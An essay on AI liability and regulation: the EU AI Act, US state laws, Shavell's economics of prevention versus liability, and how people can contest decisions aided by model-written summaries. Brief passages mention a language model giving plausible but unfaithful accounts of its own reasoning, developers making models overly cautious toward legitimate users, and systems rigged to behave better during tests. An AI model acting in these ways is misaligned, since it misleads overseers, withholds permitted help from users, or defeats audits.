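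The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and test it, including by attacking it as a misuser would.

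A Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. The Code is optional, and a provider may show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs it commits to a written framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable. Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), that will often mean using at least state-of-the-art methods, unless the company can conclusively rule out the risk with simpler ones.

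Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one option under the Code. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists it among the Code's examples of safety measures, along with phased access, in which registered users try the model before the developer opens it further. Much of the rest of the Code is about how providers organise themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to a single commitment, which requires a provider to decide who inside the company owns each risk, who monitors it, who oversees that work and who checks it independently.

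But the EU's AI Act requires providers to reduce the risk as well as document it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, access to models and recalls. If a provider's model had no refusals and nothing else kept the risk acceptable, a well-written framework shouldn't be enough to meet them.

The American state laws require less. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is small for these companies, since the duties apply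 only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Neither state tells a developer what its model must refuse. California does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that promises to train its model to refuse requests for help with weapons can get into trouble for dropping that training. But the company decides what to promise, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise little.

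### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes it as one of three major proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of the others, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for some of their models' actions. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

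Under Amodei's proposal, by contrast, the government would have to step in to stop a release. The difference matters most when the tests are inconclusive. An approval rule then holds the model back, and the public goes without its benefits in the meantime. If the government has to intervene, the public bears the risk while officials decide whether to act.

The nudification ban is the only measure here that lists particular things a system must reliably not produce. The EU's systemic-risk duties require developers to reduce a risk by whatever means work, and California and New York require a documented plan. A regulator with the power to approve models could make refusals a condition of approval, but an approval requirement doesn't itself specify any.

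### Rules that freeze a guess about risk

Amodei supplies some of the best evidence for the objection that preventive rules depend on predicting the harm. In Anthropic's experience with its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, a rigid list of requirements for future models tends to go wrong. Items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A statute is also much harder to change than a company's own policy.

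Amodei responds that governments should regulate in stages, starting with transparency laws and adding binding rules once the evidence shows what the danger is. On this view, binding rules would have been premature in 2024, but by 2026 models were plainly useful for cyberattacks. This approach works for risks that give some warning, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons, where the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe the rules were meant to prevent.

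Another way around the problem is to set the required result in law and let the method change. The nudification ban refers to the state of the art, so a filter that is adequate today may be inadequate in two years without a new vote in Parliament. The Code of Practice works similarly. Developers lose some certainty because they have no fixed list of measures to follow, but they aren't obliged to keep using an obsolete safeguard. This approach still depends on legislators having named the right harm.

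Legislators can also amend the rules. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, before the Grok scandal, and Parliament and the member states agreed on it the following May, with the nudification ban included. The ban applied less than a year after Grok's new features appeared, which is fast for the EU. McNamara told Euronews (2026) that people had seen a gap in the law and that the Omnibus was an opportunity to address it. But the ban could protect only future victims. The women and girls whose pictures were already on X had to rely on whatever remedies already existed.

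### The same model in good and bad hands

The other objection is that models are harmless until someone uses them badly, so the law should deal with how people use them. Software that can alter pictures of bodies can help a shopper try on clothes or a medical student learn anatomy. X made a similar argument after the Grok scandal, when it blamed users for their prompts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*.

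The EU regulates both users and providers. A user who sets out to make a forbidden image with a lawful tool breaks the rule on use. The provider breaks a separate rule if it could have foreseen such misuse and took no adequate precautions. The regulation expressly allows companies to develop the technical capability, and it exempts clothes-fitting and medical tools where no intimate parts show or the person consents. Under the Code of Practice, providers are also asked to consider the wider context in which people will use a model. Blaming users is a poor defence when a company has given millions of people a tool and can predict what some of them will do with it.

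Authorities that act only against harmful uses can close an app, but if the model behind it remains available, someone else can build another. The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics audited AI tools that users had put on Hugging Face and found that only 3% moderated their own output.

The objection does hold where a harmful request looks the same as a harmless one, as with the summary of the disability claimant's file. There she has to rely on the agency's own checks and her right to appeal for protection.

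It is also unclear how far a developer's duties extend once other people have the model's parameters. Indicator found that at least two of the nudification sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ban applies to AI systems put on the market, and its obvious target is the operator of such a site. The recitals mention open-source releases only in explaining that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider distributed the system. Under the ban's foreseeability test, the original provider isn't liable if users have to make significant technical modifications to get the forbidden images. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well.

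## The case for combining them: the economics of prevention and liability

Appeals can help the disability claimant and limits in the model can help the fraud victim, but neither approach can help both. A third position is that the right mix of prevention and redress depends on the harm. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s, mostly for accidents, pollution and drugs, and several have concluded that using both is often better than using either alone.

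### Four factors that decide the mix

The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell set out the standard framework in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The choice between liability and safety regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives some everyday examples. Someone felling a tree in a back garden knows more about the tree than any official could, so it makes sense to let them decide how careful to be and make them pay if it lands on the neighbour's garage. But officials can easily find out how to pasteurise milk, so a rule works well for dairies.

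Liability works badly if the injurer can't pay or the victim won't sue. A dam collapse can cost far more than the dam's owner has. Lung cancer might come from a workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither, so the patient may not know whom to sue. In both cases the injurer expects to pay for less harm than it causes, so it takes too little care.

Liability has an advantage in running costs because regulators must check companies that never hurt anyone, while courts act only after harm. Shavell (2012) showed in a simple model that this makes negligence law cheaper to enforce than regulation. But the cases that do arise are expensive. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar victims receive, a dollar or more goes to legal fees, litigants' time and other costs.

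### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a precaution costs a company $60,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $200,000 to $100,000, so the precaution saves society more than it costs. If victims always sue, the company saves the same $100,000 and takes the precaution. If they sue only 30% of the time, the company saves just $30,000 and doesn't take it.

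A rule requiring the precaution fixes that. But the rule also forces a second company, whose possible harm is only $2 million, to spend $60,000 to prevent $20,000 in expected harm. Society gains $40,000 at the first company and loses $40,000 at the second, so if the two kinds of company are equally common, the gains and losses cancel out. To avoid the losses, the regulator would have to tell the two kinds apart, which it often can't do.

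Courts could instead raise damages to make up for the victims who don't sue. Shavell's formula divides the harm by the chance that the injurer has to pay. With a 30% chance, a $10 million harm would cost the first company about $33 million in damages. It would then expect the precaution to save the full $100,000 and would take it, while the second company would still sensibly skip it. No regulator needs to know which company is which. But this works only if the court knows roughly what share of victims never sue and the company has $33 million to pay.

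Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harms larger than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 billion could cause a $10 billion harm, and a $50 million precaution would cut the chance of that harm by one percentage point. The precaution would save society an expected $100 million. But the company can't lose more than $1 billion, so it would save only $10 million and would skip the precaution even if a lawsuit were certain. Raising the damages wouldn't change this, because the company already can't pay them. The company would need at least $5 billion to lose for the precaution to be worth the cost.

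### A lower standard, with liability on top

In Shavell's model, each company chooses how much to spend on care, x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more, and an accident causes harm h. Society wants the lowest total of spending and expected harm:

x + p(x)h

A company that faces only liability minimises a different sum, in which q is the chance that victims sue and y is what the company owns:

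x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

A firm that causes harm pays damages only if someone sues, and it can't pay more than it has. If a lawsuit is not certain, or the harm would exceed the firm's assets, the firm expects to pay for less than the full harm, so it spends too little on care.

The regulator knows how potential harm varies across companies, but not how much harm any particular company could cause. If it relies on a rule alone, it can do no better than require the level of care that suits a company of average danger, which is too much for safer companies and too little for more dangerous ones.

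When both systems apply, each company takes the greater of two levels of care: what the rule requires and what the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the more dangerous companies will exceed it anyway.

The invented example also shows this if the chance of a lawsuit rises to 70% and the companies can take a simpler precaution, which costs $15,000 a year and cuts the chance of harm from 3% to 2%. Both companies should take the simpler precaution, and only the more dangerous one should add the $60,000 precaution. With liability alone, the safer company skips the simpler precaution because it would save only $14,000. With a rule alone, the regulator must either make both companies buy the $60,000 precaution or let both go without it. If a rule requires the simpler precaution and liability also applies, the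 safer company takes only that precaution. The more dangerous one also buys the $60,000 precaution, because it expects to save $70,000.

In Shavell's own numerical example, the possible harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. With a rule alone, the best standard is $86.12 of spending on care. Adding liability changes the standard, depending on what injurers own and how often victims sue:

| Injurer's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard if both apply | Injurers whose care the standard raises |
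|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those who could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those who could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the bottom row, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make anyone do more than the rule requires, so adding liability prevents no accidents. At the other extreme, if victims always sued and injurers could always pay, a rule would add nothing. Using both is best in all cases between these extremes.

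Shavell assumes that a company remains liable even if it has obeyed the rule, which is also the general legal principle. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, argue for relaxing this in some cases. In their model, courts and regulators both make mistakes, and companies don't capture the full social benefit of what they do. A company with a safe design for a nuclear plant may then not build it because it fears that a court will wrongly blame the design after an accident. A regulator can reduce that fear by approving the design beforehand. If even an unsafe plant without extra precautions would do more good than harm, approval should end liability. Otherwise it should only reduce the damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think full protection might suit vaccines but not aircraft.

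*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which developers who earn a certificate get protection from some lawsuits. Full protection is hard to justify under Schwartzstein and Shleifer's test for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because the expected harm from an unsafe model might well exceed its benefits.

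### When nobody knows what a court will require

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) also recommends a combination, but for a different reason. It assumes that companies can pay damages and that victims sue, but that companies don't know how much care a court will later decide they should have taken.

Under negligence law, a company pays only if its care fell short of the court's standard. Extra care reduces the harm and also improves the company's chances in court. When the standard is fairly predictable, a little extra care greatly reduces the risk of liability, so the company takes more care than is worthwhile. When the standard is very unpredictable, a little extra care hardly reduces that risk, and the company may escape liability no matter how careless it was, so it takes too little care.

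In this model, a safety rule always makes companies take more care, which helps if they would otherwise take too little and makes things worse if they already take too much. Kolstad and colleagues find that when a rule does help, regulators should normally set it below the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit will make companies take the additional care needed. Economists had usually recommended setting the rule at the ideal level, and the three call their conclusion "startling".

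Their example of an uncertain standard is genetic engineering, then a new technology, and their example of a settled one is car accidents. General-purpose AI is much closer to genetic engineering in 1987, because courts have barely begun to decide how much care a developer owes. For now, that favours having both a rule and liability. Once the courts settle on a standard, the same rule could lead to too much caution, and more models would turn away people like Hugging Face's investigators.

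### Applying the framework to five harms

For a wrongly denied benefit, the framework fairly clearly favours an appeal. The claimant knows what her file should contain and whom to challenge, the agency can pay, and no regulator could check every file at a reasonable cost. But she may not appeal, and appeal rates in public benefits and health coverage are evidence of how likely she is to do so. An appeal is also a weaker deterrent than a lawsuit, because an agency that loses usually pays only what it already owed. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins, the agency keeps nine-tenths of the money it wrongly withheld. Rules on notice and on testing the tool before use are therefore still worth having.

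Defamation by a chatbot also calls mainly for redress. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that a teacher has a conviction for theft. She knows the truth, whereas no regulator could write a rule containing the true facts about everybody. But the chatbot makes the statement to other people in private, so she may never hear of it. Shavell's higher damages would suit this case, because a large developer can afford them. A rule could usefully require a complaints procedure that gets false statements corrected, since it would work without anyone predicting who will be defamed.

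The four factors are much less help with self-harm after long conversations. The developer has the records and the best chance of noticing that a user is in danger, which favours liability. It can also pay, and families do sue, as the coordinated cases against OpenAI show. But causation is so hard to prove that a developer may often escape liability even when its chatbot contributed to a death, which favours a rule. It is difficult to know what that rule should require beyond obvious steps such as a referral to a crisis line. Ending the conversation might protect one user and leave another with nobody to talk to. A modest minimum requirement combined with liability seems sensible, but the four factors don't determine where to set the minimum.

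Suing people who commit AI-assisted fraud seldom works, but Shavell lists several responses to injurers who can't pay, including safety regulation, criminal law and shifting liability to someone with some control over the injurer. In a fraud that uses a cloned voice, that could be the model's developer or the firm that sells the voice tool. Choosing between them under this framework requires facts about who could stop the fraud at the lowest cost.

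*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes tort law as weak at handling misuse by customers, because judges and juries would have to define how careful the developer should have been. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a liable developer might also "easily pass its liability" to the firms that build on its model by charging them more for access. Rules against fraud are hard to apply too, because a fraudulent message can look exactly like an honest one. Voice copying is easier to regulate, because a provider can ask for proof that the speaker agreed.

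A biological attack is the clearest case for prevention. The damage could exceed what any developer could pay, the attacker may be dead or unknown, and investigators may never learn which model helped. Governments may also have information about pathogens that they can't share with companies. In Shavell's extended model, where the regulator has information that companies lack, a rule becomes more valuable the more companies underestimate the danger. Supervising a handful of developers would cost very little compared with the harm. Liability might have no more effect here than it does in the bottom row of Shavell's table.

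Some proposals would strengthen the effect of liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests charging developers for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe when their systems cause smaller harms of a related kind. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay. Both would give a developer more to lose, though even the whole industry might be unable to pay for a severe pandemic. An article in Lawfare gives tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary, role" in governing the most advanced AI, and recommends administrative regulation if only one is possible. That ranking is reasonable for biological attacks but would be a poor way to deal with wrong decisions about benefits.

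### What the calculation leaves out

Shavell's model includes only the costs of care and harm, so under it, a hearing that wouldn't change an agency's decision is just an expense. Someone who thinks hearings respect people's dignity would say the agency owes the claimant one anyway.

In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), Louis Kaplow and Shavell argue that policies should be judged only by their effects on welfare, partly because giving fairness its own weight can lead to choosing a policy that leaves everyone worse off. An economist can still count a hearing as a benefit if people value it, and Tyler's research on procedural justice suggests that they do. On this view, though, a claimant who has given up expecting anyone to listen has a weaker claim to a hearing than one who still cares, which seems backwards.

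Counting harm in dollars also understates what poor people lose. A missed $900 payment looks trivial beside a $60,000 precaution, but it may be somebody's rent. Shavell argues that the main justification for liability must be deterrence, because insurance can compensate people much more cheaply. That is a fair point about money, but an insurance payment doesn't correct a false statement or establish who was at fault.

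A more practical difficulty is that the economic models assume a regulator can specify the precaution. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their model allows for no error in setting or enforcing the rule, and that such errors would complicate the case for combining regulation with liability. An inspector can see whether a factory has installed a smoke filter, but it is much harder to establish that an AI model will refuse to help with a weapon, because the result can depend on how someone words the request. The economic models also assume that the company bears the whole cost of care. When a developer makes an AI model more cautious, users with legitimate requests bear part of the cost. A developer that fears lawsuits could therefore make its model far too cautious.

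Shavell's basic model also assumes that companies know their own risks. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the threat of liability may discourage developers of advanced AI from investigating and disclosing risks that are new and poorly understood. Regulators get much of their information from developers, so combining liability with regulation could make the regulation worse.

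Compulsory testing would help, because a developer could no longer avoid finding out whether its model is harmful. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither testing nor regulatory approval was enough without liability. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap, even if developers couldn't pay for all the harm. In a later version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first either allows immediate release or requires a trial, then uses the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. In their model, this achieves the best outcome through approval alone. The economic case for testing AI systems before release is therefore firmer than the case for any particular mix of rules and lawsuits.

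## What an affected person can contest when a general-purpose model is involved

Shavell's four factors favour an appeal when an agency wrongly denies a benefit, but a person can appeal only if there is a decision to challenge. Legislators wrote most rights to contest AI decisions with systems that approve or reject people in mind, such as loan-scoring software. A general-purpose model more often drafts, summarises or advises, and a person then makes the decision.

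The summary of the disability claimant's 200-page file left out her doctor's letter saying that she can't stand for more than ten minutes, so the official found no medical reason to renew her payment and refused the claim.

### Who made the decision

An official who uses a model's output to make a decision is still formally the decision-maker. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that AI which only analyses and presents information does not change who is responsible, because a human makes the final decision, at least in theory. They warn that people may come to rubber-stamp what the AI suggests, and expect organisations to prevent this through training and good procedures.

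Training officials helps less when the tool summarizes a file than when it recommends a decision. An official who receives a recommendation to refuse can read the file and disagree. But if a summary leaves out a letter, even an official who reads the summary carefully may refuse, because nothing in it suggests that the letter is missing. The agency bought the tool so that officials wouldn't have to read the file, but only reading it would reveal the omission.

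Britain already has a system much like this. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise interviews with claimants. When a member of parliament asked how the department kept inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, the minister replied in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) that decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that "it is an aid to case working".

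The Home Office's AI tool for summarising asylum interviews saved an average of 23 minutes per case in a pilot, according to the immigration-law website EIN. Specialists checked every pilot summary before anyone used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. After the full rollout in April 2026, specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or about 22%.

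The Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so it is hard to tell how serious those failures were or whether the 9% and the 22% measure the same thing. But even at the lower rate, decision-makers would have to catch nearly all of the mistakes themselves, which would use up time the tool is supposed to save.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that the court interpreted "decision" broadly. The disability claimant might argue that a summary nobody checks against the file should count too. She might well lose that argument, because a summary, unlike a credit score, need not point towards an outcome.

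### What the claimant can find out

The refusal might give "insufficient medical evidence" as its reason and not mention that a model was involved. The claimant would assume that the official had read her doctor's letter and found it unconvincing. She might then spend weeks trying to get a stronger letter, when she only needed to point to the one in her file.

Asylum claimants are in a similar position. The Home Office doesn't tell them that it uses AI to summarise their cases. Illingworth points out that they may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary that the decision-maker reads. According to Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy*, the Home Office has also refused to disclose the prompt (the instructions it gives the model) and has not listed the tool in the government's public register of algorithms. EIN reports on a legal opinion, published by Open Rights Group,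 that the Home Office's AI tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality. Such breaches could give applicants grounds to challenge decisions, but the opinion is not a court ruling.

An entry in a public register wouldn't be enough to notify the people affected. Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides whom to bar from working with children, now attaches an AI summary to the roughly 1,200 referrals it receives each month. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, learned this from a government transparency record and found no published accuracy figure. Such records are useful to researchers, but a care worker facing a ban is unlikely to look for one.

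The disability claimant needs both her file and the summary to prove the omission. If the agency kept the official's decision but not the summary, she could show that the agency had her letter but not that the official never saw it. Finding the cause requires further records, including the prompt, the model version and a list of the documents the software passed to the model.

Asking the model why it left out the letter won't help because, as Reed and colleagues note, a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that has no necessary connection with the truth. Running the model again won't reliably reproduce the summary either, as Illingworth showed by reconstructing the Home Office's prompt and running it a hundred times. Storing each summary is far cheaper than preserving the ability to reproduce it, so it would be a sensible minimum for any agency.

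### Contestability, recourse and explanation

A claimant who is told "insufficient medical evidence" has an explanation, but no way to contest the refusal and no recourse, which would take the refusal as correct. Researchers disagree about exactly what makes a decision contestable.

For Freiesleben and colleagues, a decision is contestable if it is wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. It can be wrong about the facts, for example if an agency refuses someone who meets the test for disability. It can also be wrong about what the recorded information supports. Suppose the agency approves anyone whose record gives them more than a 50% probability of qualifying. Its software only estimates that probability, and may be working from a record that contains mistakes. If a claimant's true probability is 70% but the software estimates 40%, the refusal is contestable even before anyone establishes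 whether she is disabled.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, though overturning the decision may require more. They distinguish contestability from justification, which concerns whether an organisation should be using the model at all rather than one person's result.

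Under Freiesleben and colleagues' definition, the official's refusal of the disability claim was contestable from the moment it was made, even if the claimant never hears about the summary. Under Huang and Grote's definition, she lacks contestability until someone gives her information that points to the error. Huang and Grote's definition is better for designing an appeal system, because a right to appeal does little for people who can't tell that anything went wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues' definition is more useful to the reviewer, who has to know when to reverse a decision.

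Both papers are mainly about software that makes predictions. Huang and Grote set aside cases in which a model only advises a human. They explain that these cases are harder because the human may misuse good advice or make up for bad advice.

### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision: wrong data, neglected evidence, and disagreement between equally good models.

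Wrong data is the simplest thing to contest. A bank might have collected the court records of someone else with the same name as the applicant. If correcting the record changes the software's answer, the bank can't defend the original decision without casting doubt on its own software. The applicant therefore needs to be able to see the data and test whether correcting it changes the answer.

The disability claimant can object that the agency neglected evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and handwritten notes. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the professor knew, but not once the professor has seen the drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the decision-maker always makes the best possible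 prediction from the evidence, which no real agency does. But the claimant has little need for this proof if the law already requires officials to consider medical evidence. The agency also can't complain that she should have sent the letter sooner, because it was in her file all along.

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity. Anyone who builds a predictive model makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start its training. Changing these choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about particular people.

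Suppose an agency could have built ten equally good models to decide disability claims, and that six would refuse a certain claimant and four would approve her. Six of the models are wrong if her record supports approval, and four are wrong if it supports refusal. An agency that picked one of the ten at random therefore had at least a 40% chance of picking one that would get her case wrong.

The split shows that her result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to review her case but a weak reason to reverse the decision automatically. It doesn't mean that a refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusing was right, all six models that refused her were right, including the agency's. Agreement between models doesn't prove accuracy either, since ten models trained on the same faulty records may all make the same mistake.

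A rough equivalent for a summary would be to run the model ten times on the same file. If four of the summaries left out the doctor's letter, the agency would know the tool was unreliable for files like hers. Each omission would be easy to confirm by checking the file, unlike a disputed prediction.

### What counterfactual explanations can show

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "your loan would have been approved if your income had been $5,000 higher". Organisations can generate these explanations easily without revealing how their software works, and they are a popular form of recourse.

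Huang and Grote find that explanations of what would have changed a decision can also reveal discrimination. They discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. It would help Behm to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his condition lowered the score and had little to do with the job. An explanation that an applicant would have got an interview if he had been white might be enough on its own to show discrimination.

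Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find mistakes in the data. A bank that has recorded the wrong debts for a mortgage applicant might tell her that she would have qualified with a lower debt-to-income ratio. She may then notice the error, because she can work out that her ratio is already that low. But the bank might just as easily have told her that a smaller loan would have been approved, which is also true but less likely to expose the error. Showing her the record is simpler and more reliable.

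The organisation usually chooses which counterfactual to disclose, and it has little reason to choose an embarrassing one. Disclosing every counterfactual isn't practical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Huang and Grote give the example of software that rejects a non-white woman and would still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. They suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the system, with help from a case worker who understands it.

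Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical. Suppose a bank rejects one applicant and accepts another who is almost identical. If the two deserve the same treatment, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it might be the acceptance. They show that the same problem affects LIME and Anchors, two other common methods of explaining a model's output. All three can show that the model makes a mistake near the applicant's case without showing that it made one in hers.

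Huang and Grote ask what should trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should reverse a decision, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave aside discrimination, where counterfactual explanations are most useful.

The disability claimant would need to know whether the official would have approved her claim if the summary had mentioned the letter. No software can calculate that, because the official's judgment is part of the process. The easiest way to find out is to give a reviewer the letter.

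### Testing a system without filing a lawsuit

People who sue can often force an organisation to hand over evidence, but most disputes never reach a court. In March 2026, Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposed a right to test a system as soon as it has contributed to an adverse decision. Stewart calls the procedure counterfactual interrogation and starts from five ways in which a challenge can break down:

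| Breakdown | What it would mean for the disability claimant |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The agency gives no reason for the refusal |
| Explanation without evidence | The agency says her medical evidence was insufficient but won't show her the summary |
| Evidence without a forum | She sees that the summary omits the letter but has nowhere to appeal |
| A forum without standards | A reviewer hears her appeal but can decide it on any basis |
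| Standards without remedies | The reviewer agrees with her but nobody restores the payment |

Most existing rules deal with opacity, whereas Stewart concentrates on access to evidence. He examined 168 legal and regulatory challenges from 19 countries, of which 120 had ended. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 concluded cases where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. All four claimants who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access to evidence, because an American law, Section 230, shields platforms from such claims.

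These figures don't show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and a strong case is more likely to persuade a judge to order disclosure. Eleven cases is also a very small group, and a single researcher classified them all. The classification probably widened the gap, because in borderline cases Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that tend to have better cases anyway.

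Under the proposal, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see how the scores changed, but not how the model worked inside. The organisation would have to run these tests on the same version of the model that contributed to the decision. Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant who scored 0.42 when she needed 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71.

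She would have grounds for an appeal because the change turned a rejection into an acceptance. A shift of more than 15 percentile points in her ranking could also be enough, or more than five if she was already close to the threshold. Three or more changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination could be enough too. The employer would have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse the decision. It would also have to keep logs for three years, and missing records would count against it.

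The 50-test limit is meant to stop people from working out how to game the system. Companies might cheat too, by making the software behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced audits that use unfamiliar changes.

The right would apply even when a human made the decision and used the score only as advice. If an employer replies that a manager reached the same conclusion independently, Stewart answers that the score either influenced the manager, in which case the employer must explain it, or didn't, in which case it is unclear why the employer uses it. The argument applies equally to a summary. If the official relied on it, the omission matters, and if she read the whole file, the agency should be able to say how she assessed the letter.

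The testing procedure works less well for summaries, because they have no score or threshold. The claimant could move the letter to the front of the file and check whether a new summary mentions it, which might help the agency find the fault. To win her appeal, though, she needs only the original summary and the letter. A general-purpose model's summary can therefore be easier to challenge than a credit score, because anyone who can read the file can check it.

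### Who can correct the fault

The letter might have gone missing for several reasons. Perhaps the agency's scanner produced an unreadable page. The software company that built the tool may have cut off files after 150 pages, or the agency's prompt may have asked only about work history. The model might also tend to overlook material in the middle of long documents, which only its provider could fix properly.

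Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is divided along this chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The companies that adapt the model are often smaller and less expert. The organisation that uses it knows what could go wrong in its own work but may never hear about weaknesses others have found. Some of that information is commercially confidential, and some faults appear only when the parts are combined. The recipient, at the end of the chain, had no part in producing the result. Microsoft, which has an interest in how regulators divide responsibility between suppliers and customers, supported the research financially, but the description fits the asylum tool well.

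In *From Stem to Stern*, a research workshop proposal, Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024) ask what a person is contesting when many organisations contributed to a result, and who has to answer for it. They call this the "many hands problem". They also want people to be able to challenge what happens earlier in the chain, including working conditions and the use of personal data. The proposal raises questions for researchers without trying to answer them.

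American product liability law lets an injured person claim against every company in the chain of sale and leaves the companies to settle who pays. But Wang and colleagues point out that the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier played a substantial part in building it into the product. That rule assumes the component remains separate from the product. Once another company has trained a general-purpose model further and built it into a tool, a court may struggle to tell whose work caused a failure.

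Under the EU's AI Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, and the original provider must help it comply (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). But the Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, which might include summarising.

None of this should delay the claimant's appeal. Whatever caused the omission, the agency can read the letter and restore her payment the same day. She should have to deal only with the agency, which can pursue its suppliers under its contracts. Stewart similarly wants contracts to bind outside suppliers to the duty to allow testing, so that an organisation can't avoid that duty by buying a system.

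Preventing the next omission is harder, because neither the provider nor other agencies that use the same model will learn about a successful appeal unless the agency reports it. A duty to report confirmed faults to the provider would make appeals much more useful for improving models.

### Regulating the use or the model

Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators generally target what people use AI for and what happens as a result, rather than its technical details. Systems built to make decisions have similar problems whether they select tenants or job applicants, so one set of rules on notice, discrimination and explanation can cover many of them. The uses of a general-purpose model have much less in common. A children's story and a legal brief raise different concerns even if the same model wrote both. Rules for the model itself therefore tend to rely on things that are easy to measure,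 such as the computing power used in training, from which regulators can learn little about any particular harm.

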